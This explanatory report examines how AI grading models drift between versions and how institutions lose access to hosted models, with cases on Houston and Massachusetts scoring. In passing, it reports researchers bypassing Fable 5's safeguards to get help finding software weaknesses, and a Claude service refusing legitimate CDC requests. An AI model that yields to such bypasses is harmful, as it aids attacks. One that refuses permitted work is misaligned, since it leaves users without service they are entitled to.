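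Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 did not help. That range includes the 0.15 that Mistral AI recommends for 3.2, as Willison noted. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning helped somewhat. The share of anchors with the most common score fell from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature, but the scores still varied much less than 3.1's. The collapse also depended on the subject. On 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with a planted bug, 3.2 was more lenient than 3.1 but separated good code from bad almost as well, so a university that tested the update only on programming exercises would not have found the problem with essays.

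The 59% turnover for Mistral in the table is less informative than it looks. When nearly all scores are equal, the selection depends mostly on how the software breaks ties, and drawing the winners by lot would change 70% of the top 30% on average. Mistral Small 3.1 was already erratic, since 38% of its own top 30% changed when it scored the proposals again. In an appendix to the paper, the turnover beyond ordinary noise is 14 percentage points for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. Those figures imply a total turnover of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, but the totals in the main results are 59% and 39%. The collapse onto a single score does not depend on this calculation.

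Zhang and Yang tested whether two versions of a model would agree more closely if given more information. Using Qwen and Gemma, they added the same list of facts about each proposal to both versions' prompts. Any effect on the gap between versions was smaller than 0.14 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect as relevant ones.

### Testing a version before it counts

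Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on anchors from the institution's own field, some known to be good and some known to be flawed. Both versions score all of them more than once. The institution then asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new version stopped telling work apart? If it gives more than half of the anchors the same score, or if the good and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, withhold it.
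2. Has the order changed by more than noise? If τ between the versions is lower than τ between two runs of either version, rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one.
3. Has only the scale shifted? If more than 10% of the anchors cross the pass mark, calibrate.

The order prevents an institution from calibrating scores that contain no information. About 24 anchors are enough for a healthy model if they deliberately include both good and flawed work. When Zhang and Yang picked eight anchors at random, they could not calculate the gap between the two groups in 62% of the draws. The gap is also a weaker warning sign than the concentration of scores on one value. Mistral Small 3.2's gap was so close to the limit that only about half of the redrawn anchor sets triggered the alarm, while its concentration on one score was unmistakable.

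Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested them on two new pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the acceptance mark, which called for calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% crossed the mark. Calibration reduced that share to 19%. In the second pair, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the more capable model was more lenient by 0.42 standard deviations. These results contradict the common assumption that newer models are harsher, which Zhang and Yang had set out to test.

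The two trials did not test the second question, because the rule that Zhang and Yang fixed beforehand covered only the gap between good and flawed anchors and the share crossing the mark. On the GPT anchors, τ between the versions was .85, below the .89 and .92 for two runs of the same version, so the three-question test would have required rescoring. It would also have required rescoring for Qwen, which Zhang and Yang classify mainly as a shifted scale. With real models, the answer to the second question may almost always be yes. A university loses little by rescoring in response, because rescoring a whole class with one version usually costs a few dollars or takes a night on its own machine.

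The 50% limit in the first question also depends on the scale. People may exceed it themselves on a form with only four possible ratings. At the conference in the next experiment, human reviewers gave a single rating out of four 57.5% of the time. An institution with a short scale should compare how often the new version gives its most common rating with how often its human markers give theirs.

An adapter makes switching to another company's model as easy as updating to the next version, but a switch needs the test at least as much as an update does. Zhang and Yang compared 12 such switches on the same proposals, and between 40% and 77% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

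### Claude and Gemini as conference reviewers

An outsider can compare two versions of a hosted model as long as the company offers both. Guo (2026) did this in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* with 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In November 2026, the models reviewed submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, after the first human reviews but before the decisions. Each model received the main text of a paper and the official review form, and rated the paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counts a 3 or 4 as acceptance.

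Two comparisons used randomly drawn papers:

| Older → newer version | Papers | Accepted by the older | Accepted by the newer | Moved from accept to reject | Moved from reject to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash → Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | 32 | 0 |

The drops of 52 and 53 percentage points are too large to be noise between runs. When Guo reran each of the four models on a smaller sample of up to 24 papers, one verdict changed for each Opus version, five for Gemini 3.8 Flash and three for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

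Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. In order of release, they accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of the papers in the small sample, while 31% of the human reviews favoured acceptance. By that standard, the first three versions were too generous and the last two too harsh. A conference that had set a threshold for one version would have had to reset it with nearly every release.

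Telling the models the acceptance rate did not correct how they used the rating scale. When Guo asked them to rate papers so that roughly the top 30% would receive a 3 or 4, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A model that reviews one paper at a time cannot compare it with other submissions, so it may have no good way to follow such an instruction.

OpenAI's models appeared steadier, with acceptance rates between 0% and 29%, but some did so because they used little of the scoring scale. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers, and a 1 or 2 to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at leading conferences. An institution that monitored only the acceptance rate could mistake such a model for a reliable grader.

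The Opus update changed the order of the papers less than it changed the verdicts. Guo also asked each model to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of .73, although the acceptance rates were 44 percentage points apart. Repeat runs of the same version on the smaller sample had correlations of .94 and .87, so the update seems to have changed the order somewhat as well as shifting the scale.

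If each version accepts the top 30% by its own percentiles, the two Opus versions agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they use their ratings. This cutoff suits a conference with limited places better than a course, where it would fail the same share of students however good the class was. Guo found no clear sign that these cutoffs brought either version closer to the human ratings.

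### Swapping the critiques

A harsher verdict can come from a harsher reading of the paper or from a stricter conversion of the same reading into a number. Guo separated the two by exchanging critiques between versions. The first step was to remove from each review all scores and every sentence that mentioned acceptance, rejection or a recommendation. Each version then rated both its own critique and the other version's, in a fresh session and without seeing the paper. For 79 papers, the shares accepted were approximately:

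| Critique written by | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 28% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

In the original reviews of these papers, Opus 4.6 had accepted 65% and Opus 5.5 had accepted 14%, a drop of 51 points. Guo splits the drop into three parts, which small rounding differences affect here:

critique: ½[(0 − 28) + (7 − 50)] ≈ −35

scorer: ½[(50 − 28) + (7 − 0)] ≈ +14

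verdict: (14 − 7) − (65 − 28) = −30

The first line is the effect of switching from the old version's critiques to the new version's with the same scorer, averaged over the two scorers. The second is the effect of switching scorers with the same critiques. The third is the part of the drop that the critiques don't explain. Opus 4.6 accepted far more papers in its own reviews than when it scored papers from its own critiques, while Opus 5.5 accepted only slightly more. The three parts add up to the whole drop by construction, so their sum is not evidence for the explanation.

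The critiques from Opus 5.5 were clearly harsher. When GPT-6.1 Sol did the rating instead of either Opus version, the effect was again 35 points. It was still 24 points after another model rewrote every critique in neutral language, so tone explained only part of it. The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If that check is sound, Opus 5.5 was mostly finding more real faults, and a conference might welcome its critiques but distrust its ratings.

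The effect of the scorer is less certain. Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Opus 4.6 when given only a critique, but 14 points harsher when Guo also showed the scorers the paper, in a test on 22 papers. The effect of the critiques was similar in both set-ups. In the Gemini pair, which Guo tested without showing the scorers the papers, the critiques accounted for 51 of the 71 points lost on 24 papers and the scorer for almost none.

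On appeal, a reviewer who compared several students' results from Mistral Small 3.2 could notice that very different comments all came with the same score. After an update like the one to Opus 5.5, the comments would match the lower mark and most of them would be correct. A reviewer could then find nothing wrong with an individual result and not notice that a much more lenient model had graded last year's students.

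### Which version is closer to the decisions

Guo has promised to compare the models with the conference's final decisions, using an analysis specified in advance. One test will check whether the older and newer versions are equally good at ranking accepted papers above rejected ones. As of early December 2026, the comparison was not yet possible because ICLR planned to announce its decisions on 16 December. The results so far show that the versions differ, but not which one a conference should prefer.

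The decisions will be an imperfect standard. Across 36,464 submissions, one human reviewer's rating correlated at only .20 with the average of the other two. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at .44 with the average of two reviewers, compared with .23 for a third reviewer, though the difference could be due to chance.

Guo used undecided papers because a model may have memorised the decisions on older ones. Given the titles of 60 papers already decided at the previous year's conference, Opus 5.5 recognised 28. It named a first author 27 times and was right each time. Opus 4.6 recognised one paper. A university could have the same problem if it tests an update on published essays that only the new version was trained on, but it can avoid this by using unpublished anchors.

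### Keeping the old version

Downloadable weights did not prevent the worst failure in these experiments, since both versions of Mistral Small are open-weight, but they give an institution a way to avoid the consequences. A department with a copy of 3.1 can download 3.2, run both on the same essays, and decline the update if the scores collapse. Each version takes up about 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a machine that can run one can run the other afterwards. The department needs only extra storage and time.

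Keeping the weights also makes a comparison between versions more conclusive. Zhang and Yang could attribute the differences within each open-weight family to the new model files and ordinary sampling noise. They treat their GPT results as descriptive because OpenAI could change how it serves even a dated version without announcing it. Guo faced the same limit with all 20 hosted models.

Users who decline an update may lose little accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four successive releases of MiniMax, a Chinese model family, on four sets of human judgments. None of the nine comparisons between neighbouring releases showed a reliable gain. The paper also compared four sizes of Qwen3. Only the step from the smallest to the second smallest gave a clear improvement, on two of the four sets.

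But refusing every update would have kept an institution on Gemma 3, which was much worse than Gemma 4 at separating good proposals from flawed ones. It would also have kept institutions using Mistral Small 3.1 on a model that ranked the same proposals quite differently from one run to the next. A department in that position should look for a third model and test it in the same way.

A department should grade a whole year group with the same version, whichever it chooses, and keep the old version until the last appeal against that version's grades is over. Customers of hosted models can do this only while the company keeps the old version running. All five versions of Opus were still available to Guo in November 2026, nine months after the first was released.

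## Hosted models withdrawn from their users

An institution can keep an old grader until the last appeal is over only if it still has access to the model. Access to a hosted model can end because the supplier retires it, a government forbids its own offices to use the supplier, or a government orders the supplier to cut off the model's users. All three have happened since 2023. The people affected were mostly researchers, office staff, military analysts and programmers who used the models for general purposes. Almost none were grading, so the consequences for grades have to be inferred from how each withdrawal worked.

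An institution that loses its hosted grading model still has to mark new papers and answer questions about past scores. An adapter helps with the new papers, but those questions are harder to answer because rerunning the past grading requires the old model.

### Retirement by the supplier

OpenAI's Codex turned plain English instructions into code. Developers had used it for free since 2021, in what OpenAI called a limited beta. In March 2023, the company emailed them that it would end access on 23 March, about three days later, and advised them to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

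The advice to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo was reasonable for programmers who wanted working code. The newer model was good at programming, and keeping an old one online ties up expensive hardware. But researchers could not test claims about Codex by running GPT-3.5 Turbo. AI as Normal Technology pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and objected that nobody could check or build on those results once the model was gone. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 Turbo also did not yet provide token probabilities, which some research methods depend on.

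OpenAI partly reversed the withdrawal within days and kept Codex available to researchers who applied for access. AI as Normal Technology called this inadequate because OpenAI would still decide who could rerun the experiments. There is no easy answer to whether research should rely on closed models at all. Most people use closed models, so a field that ignored them would miss much of what matters.

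Suppliers have since given longer notice. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 Preview from developers in July. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. That November it also committed to preserving the weights of those models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring back a retired model, but the commitment does not give customers a right to run one.

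Sixty days' notice can still be too short for a university. Suppose a department publishes its grades on 1 June and accepts appeals until 30 September. If the supplier announces on 2 June that it will withdraw the model in 60 days, the model becomes unavailable on 1 August, and the department can't rerun the grader for any appeal that arrives in the last two months.

Before the closure, however, the department can grade every paper several more times and save the replies, so that it can later check whether a disputed score was typical of that grader. It can also run the old and new models on the same papers while both are available.

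A department would do better to score its anchor set when it first adopts the grader than to wait for the announcement. The saved scores are enough to compare a successor with the old model, even if the old one is withdrawn without notice. But once the old model is gone, the department can't run new tests on it, like the ones Habibullah and colleagues used to trace the false zeros to the preamble.

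Mistral-7B's retirement had milder consequences. When Mistral AI retired its hosted version in March 2025, customers could move to another host or to their own machines because the weights are still available. Ideally, they would have tested the new copy on already graded papers while the old one was still running. The researchers at Masaryk University probably ran the model after that date, since their study also includes gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

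### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a phase-out of six months for agencies such as the Defense Department. The order followed a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic sued, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists what the agencies did next. Some examples:

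| Agency | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on a platform that agencies share | 27 February |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February |
| Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use, and removed the models by the end of the week | 2 March |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | 3 March |
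| National Nuclear Security Administration | Told teams to pause work it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI | early March |
| Defense Department | Gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | 5 March |

The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An institution would do better to list its dependencies and possible alternatives before it loses a supplier.

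The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, had launched the shared platform, USAi.gov, in August 2025. GSA says agencies can use it to test and deploy models from leading providers at no cost. When its users lost Claude, they could still use the other companies' models, and this continued access is the main benefit of a replaceable design. Because the platform was central, one office could also remove a supplier for every agency that used it.

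The order affected people who had no contract with Anthropic. One of the company's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. A vendor of marking software could likewise replace the model that does the grading, possibly without telling the schools that buy it, so a school should ask which model the software uses and require notice of any change.

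### StateChat moves to GPT-4.1

StateChat, the State Department's internal chatbot, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports, based on an internal document, that the department moved it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Employees with custom versions built on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the president's order, to move them to another approved model.

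The switch kept StateChat running but made its information older. GPT-4.1's data went up to May 2024, while a person familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the Claude version had data from as late as June 2025, a difference of 13 months. A similar switch could cause errors in grading. If a model's data ends in May 2024, it doesn't include the result of that November's US presidential election, and the model might mark a correct answer about the winner wrong unless the rubric gives the result.

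The department could change the model behind StateChat once for everybody, but each custom tool had its own instructions, written with Claude in mind, and had to be moved separately. On the KAUST exams, three sentences that one model handled well made another stop awarding marks. A week is not long to look for such faults, especially for employees with other work to do.

The department could not have kept a copy of Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. A copy would have been little use to it anyway, because the president's order covered all use of Anthropic's technology, including on the government's own machines. An order against a company that does publish its weights could be just as broad, and some governments already restrict foreign open-weight models. An outside reviewer would have been free to run a saved copy, but a reviewer with the original prompts could have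 used the hosted version, which was still on sale to other customers.

On 26 March the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred civilian agencies from carrying out the president's ban on Claude (*Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). The injunction took effect seven days later. On 3 April GSA announced that it was restoring Anthropic's models to its own chatbot, its public-facing services and its purchasing list. The injunction allowed agencies to use Claude again but did not require them to.

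An office using Claude to score grant applications that spring might have had one grader in February, another in March and the first again in April. An adapter would have made both switches easy, but applicants in March could have faced a higher or lower effective pass mark than the others. The office would have had to calibrate the temporary grader within days, or rescore all the applications with a single model after choosing one.

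### Seven months to leave the Pentagon

The Pentagon took much longer to replace Claude. The model was part of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that military analysts use to sort intelligence. A source in The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) said Palantir would have to change the model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers had used Claude to build agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and expected to lose them in the switch. Some staff were delaying the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude.

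In mid-March Cameron Stanley, who heads AI at the Pentagon, expected to need over a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic tools that US forces were using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in an interview that the replacement was about 90% complete and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026, a Korean summary of the BBC's story).

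An adapter would have removed only part of this work, because the agents depended on how Claude behaved and new models also need approval. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the security of each new version of Claude and compare its answers with those of people and other models before the Pentagon uses it. A replacement from another company presumably needs at least as much testing. A university would likewise need time to check a new grading model on papers that people have marked.

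Michael told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. He also said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, faster than either. Michael wrote the memo that justified breaking with Anthropic, so his praise of the replacements is weak evidence that they were better.

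That memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The district court found it undisputed that the company could do neither. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic can't view, alter or shut it down, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model. The Pentagon therefore had one of the main benefits of downloaded weights, a copy that the supplier couldn't take away. It lost Claude because its own leadership ordered the removal.

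The lawsuits have left the Pentagon and the civilian agencies under different rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and each designation was challenged in a different court. On 27 August a judge in California struck down one designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing its wider measures against the company, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements.

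On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of an overly restricted model shutting down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

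### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and gave a few security partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including US residents and Anthropic's own staff. The company announced the same day that it was disabling the models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

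The company shut out Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same weaknesses.

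Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout. A university with an adapter could have switched from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 that evening and continued marking once it had checked the new model's scores. A university whose software worked only with Fable 5 would have had no grader for 19 days in June, when many universities mark exams.

Switching to another company's newest model might not have worked. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 June that, at the administration's request, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the government. Having two suppliers offers less protection than it seems to if both are subject to the same government. For grading, an older model from either company would probably have been a safer backup than the latest one,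 and a model on the university's own machine would probably have been safer still.

The directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so a more selective shutdown would have helped American users but few people at a university in Brno or Leeds. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that developers in India lost the models overnight. Under a selective shutdown, American universities with international staff would have needed a way to separate their users by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed nationality controls for AI users.

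Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a change that matters for grading. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. It stops the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

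Suppose a university used Fable 5 to grade programming exams like those at KAUST, or reports on a phishing attack like those at Masaryk. After 1 July, Opus 4.8 might have graded a few of the students' papers and Fable 5 the rest. The university could tell which model graded each paper only if its software saved the notices. If the software recorded the name of the model it had requested, the record would be wrong for the papers Opus 4.8 graded. Regrading a paper from early June could also produce a different score, because Opus 4.8 might grade it this time even though the university had requested Fable 5 again.

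Safeguards had already interfered with legitimate work in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service.

A downloaded model would have avoided both problems, because nobody could have switched off the university's copy remotely or placed a new classifier in front of it. But a developer that later finds a serious danger can't recall downloaded copies, which is a strong argument against publishing the weights of the most capable models. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted in June but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Grading doesn't require exceptional hacking ability, so a university can usually avoid the conflict between permanence and safety by choosing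 a less capable model.

### Dated versions, notice and contracts

Many universities would rather not run their own servers, and they can argue that they don't need to. They can negotiate a contract that gives them a dated version of a hosted model and several months' notice before the provider withdraws it.

This works well for ordinary retirements, which every user of a hosted model will eventually face. Since Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models, a university could also ask for a contract that goes beyond today's standard terms and gives it the right to have disputed papers rerun for a year after a model closes. The university would have to trust the company to use the same weights and settings, but it could test this by including some anchor papers whose old scores it had kept.

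The researchers who used Codex had a fixed version but no contract guaranteeing notice of its withdrawal, because the service was a free trial. With 60 or 90 days' notice, they could have finished experiments and saved more of the model's output, but they still couldn't have answered a question that came up a year later.

The federal government told its agencies to stop using Claude; Anthropic had not withdrawn it. The Pentagon had a two-year agreement with Anthropic, signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million, and the company had repeatedly offered to help with a move to another supplier. Better terms would not have helped the agencies, because a contract with a supplier can't protect a customer against an order from its own government. A public university could be in the same position if its ministry banned a supplier.

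The supplier of Fable 5 could not have honoured a notice clause, because the directive took effect immediately and a contract can't oblige a company to break the law. Specifying a dated version would not have been enough either, because the new classifier changed the service without changing the model's name. A university should therefore also ask for notice of new safeguards and of any rule that sends requests to another model.

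Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the US military depends on unless the government approves first. This is stronger protection than a contract can give, and no university can impose such a rule on its suppliers.

How much a university should worry about losing a hosted model depends on what it needs the model for. If a student thinks an essay deserved a higher mark, a lecturer can mark it again, which is usually a better remedy than running the same grader again. Good records and a hosted model on sensible terms are enough for most such disputes.

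Saved scores are less adequate when the complaint is about the grader itself. Suppose several students say that it marks down people who write in a second language. The saved scores can show whether those students got lower marks than lecturers would have given them. To find out whether their phrasing was the cause, an investigator would correct the language in some of the essays without changing the ideas, then have the same grader score both versions. If the model has been retired, the investigator can only run the test on a different one. A university that expects such complaints, or uses the grader for decisions such as admission, has good reason to choose a model whose weights it can keep.

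## Scores that teachers and students could not check in Houston and Massachusetts

Records and saved weights help in a dispute only if the person who received the score, or someone acting for them, can obtain those materials. Houston's teachers risked losing their jobs over ratings that nobody outside a software company could recalculate. In Massachusetts, a teacher who had access to the essays read them and found that some scores were wrong. The Houston ratings came from a statistical formula. The Massachusetts scores came from a system trained on essays that people had marked, and the state has not said what kind of model it uses. Neither case is evidence about open-weight language models.

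### Houston's secret formula

In the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district began to rate teachers partly by how much their students' test scores improved. The software company SAS calculated this for the district with a method called EVAAS. The ruling in the lawsuit that followed, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), describes the method in outline. SAS compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty:

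index = (growth above or below average) / (standard error)

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. If a teacher's students gained 3 points less than average, a standard error of 1.50 would give an index of −2.00 and a rating of "below", while a standard error of 1.49 would give −2.01 and "well below". The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99.

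From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district called these results value-added scores and added low scores to its reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years. This was far fewer than the goal implied, but enough for the court to find a realistic threat to teachers' jobs.

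The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. They wanted the data and algorithms they needed to check the teachers' scores, including the equations, source code and decision rules. The district refused, both in the lawsuit and in response to the union's public-records requests, because SAS treated the material as a trade secret and had not shown it to the district either. Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of their students with the share of instruction the district credited to the teacher. A teacher could use the list to spot a student who didn't belong on it, but not to recalculate the score.

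The court counted a score as accurate if SAS had followed its own method, with the right data and working software, whether or not the method measured good teaching. Even accuracy in this narrow sense was impossible to check. The district admitted that it neither verified the scores nor paid anyone else to. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite seeing far more of the computer code than a teacher could.

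### Why one correction could change other scores

When teachers asked why the district couldn't recalculate a single score, it replied that SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay again, and other teachers' scores might change. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that teachers could not verify their own scores without the data behind everyone else's.

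A simplified example shows how this can happen. Four teachers' students gain 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, and each teacher's score is the difference from the group's average:

| Teacher | Gain, with an error | Score (average 5) | Gain, corrected | Score (average 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 6 | +1 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 8 | +3 | 8 | +2 |

Correcting A's gain lowers every other teacher's score by 1, although nothing about their students has changed. In a group of 4,000 teachers, the same correction would lower the other scores by 0.001. The court did not establish how large the effect was in Houston, but SAS reported scores to two decimal places, and a difference of 0.01 could change a rating.

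A language model that grades each paper in a fresh session avoids this problem, but calibration can bring it back. If an institution has fitted an offset to 100 anchor essays and the human mark for one of them was 100 points too low, correcting that mark raises every student's calibrated score by 1 point. A reviewer therefore needs to see the anchor marks as well as the disputed paper.

### The claim that survived

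The district asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial. On 4 May 2017 the court refused on one claim, procedural due process, which is the right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away. Earlier decisions required a district to give a teacher reasons for dismissal detailed enough to show any error in them.

The court relied mainly on a case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed before they could have them tested independently. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and a chance to question its director, but an appeals court held that this was not enough. The Houston court agreed with the teachers that they, too, needed a way to test the result for themselves.

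The district objected that the Constitution could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The court agreed but said that the secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public agency can't make important decisions fairly with a secret algorithm, the court reasoned, the remedy is to stop using it for those decisions. The district also argued that a low score was only one factor a hearing officer could consider. The court did not believe that an officer could freely ignore the score that the district used to define ineffective teachers.

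The teachers' other three claims failed. They argued that the ratings had no rational connection to good teaching, but the law allows a government to use an imprecise measure, and their own expert had conceded that there was good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. They argued that the system was too vague, but the district had told them that they could lose their jobs over low scores. The third was an equal protection claim that supervisors had adjusted classroom ratings to match the scores. The court therefore did not find the scores wrong or the method unlawful in itself.

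The case never went to trial. The district settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*), agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores. It had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, the restriction applies as long as a teacher can't independently test or challenge the score. The district could still use a method that teachers could check.

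### A zero that should have been a six

Massachusetts scores essays in its annual state tests, the MCAS, partly by computer, as the state's education department (DESE) explains in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. People first score thousands of essays, which the system uses as examples. In grades 3 to 8, the computer then gives each essay its first score, and trained people check 10% of them. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay.

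The state sends preliminary results to school districts each year and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed scores that did not match the essays and told a principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. She found that one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

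Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) gives the state's account of what followed. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The review also included a second check of the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches. The problem was resolved in early August, before families usually receive the full reports. The state blamed "a temporary technical issue", but there seems to be no public explanation of what failed or how Cognia found the other essays.

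The state reported about 1,400 wrong scores out of 750,000 and said they affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Perhaps many of the corrections did not change a student's reported result, but the state did not say so.

It is also unclear why the human checks did not reveal the problem. If all the affected essays were in grades 3 to 8 and the 10% sample was random, people would have read about 140 of them. But those 140 would have been among roughly 75,000 checked essays, too few to noticeably change an average measure of agreement. Checking a larger share of essays, as Crocker-Roberge suggested might be necessary, would help less than following up every large difference between the computer's score and the person's.

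Some of the scores may have been wrong because of how the system judged writing, not because of a temporary fault. The evidence is weak, since it comes from a newsletter by the company ClassCloud. According to the newsletter, Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the computer had taken points off students who quoted the reading passage without quotation marks.

The people in Lowell could find the error without the scoring software because they had the essays and knew how to mark them. Houston's teachers couldn't check their scores this way, because the scores were calculated from the test results of many students, most of whom they had never taught.

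### Asking a person to mark it again

Human rescoring is the obvious remedy for a single essay, and Texas has used it on a large scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises a report by The Texas Tribune, schools filed 64,489 rescoring requests for the state's reading tests in spring 2026. Human markers raised over 13,300 scores, about one in five. Computers had given 58% of the raised scores and people the other 42%, but we can't tell which made mistakes more often without knowing how many requests concerned each group.

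A higher score on a second reading doesn't prove that the first was wrong. In a lawsuit over the Texas system, district leaders pointed to the many scores that rose after rescoring. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that the court was not persuaded, partly because written answers "do not lend themselves to precise scores".

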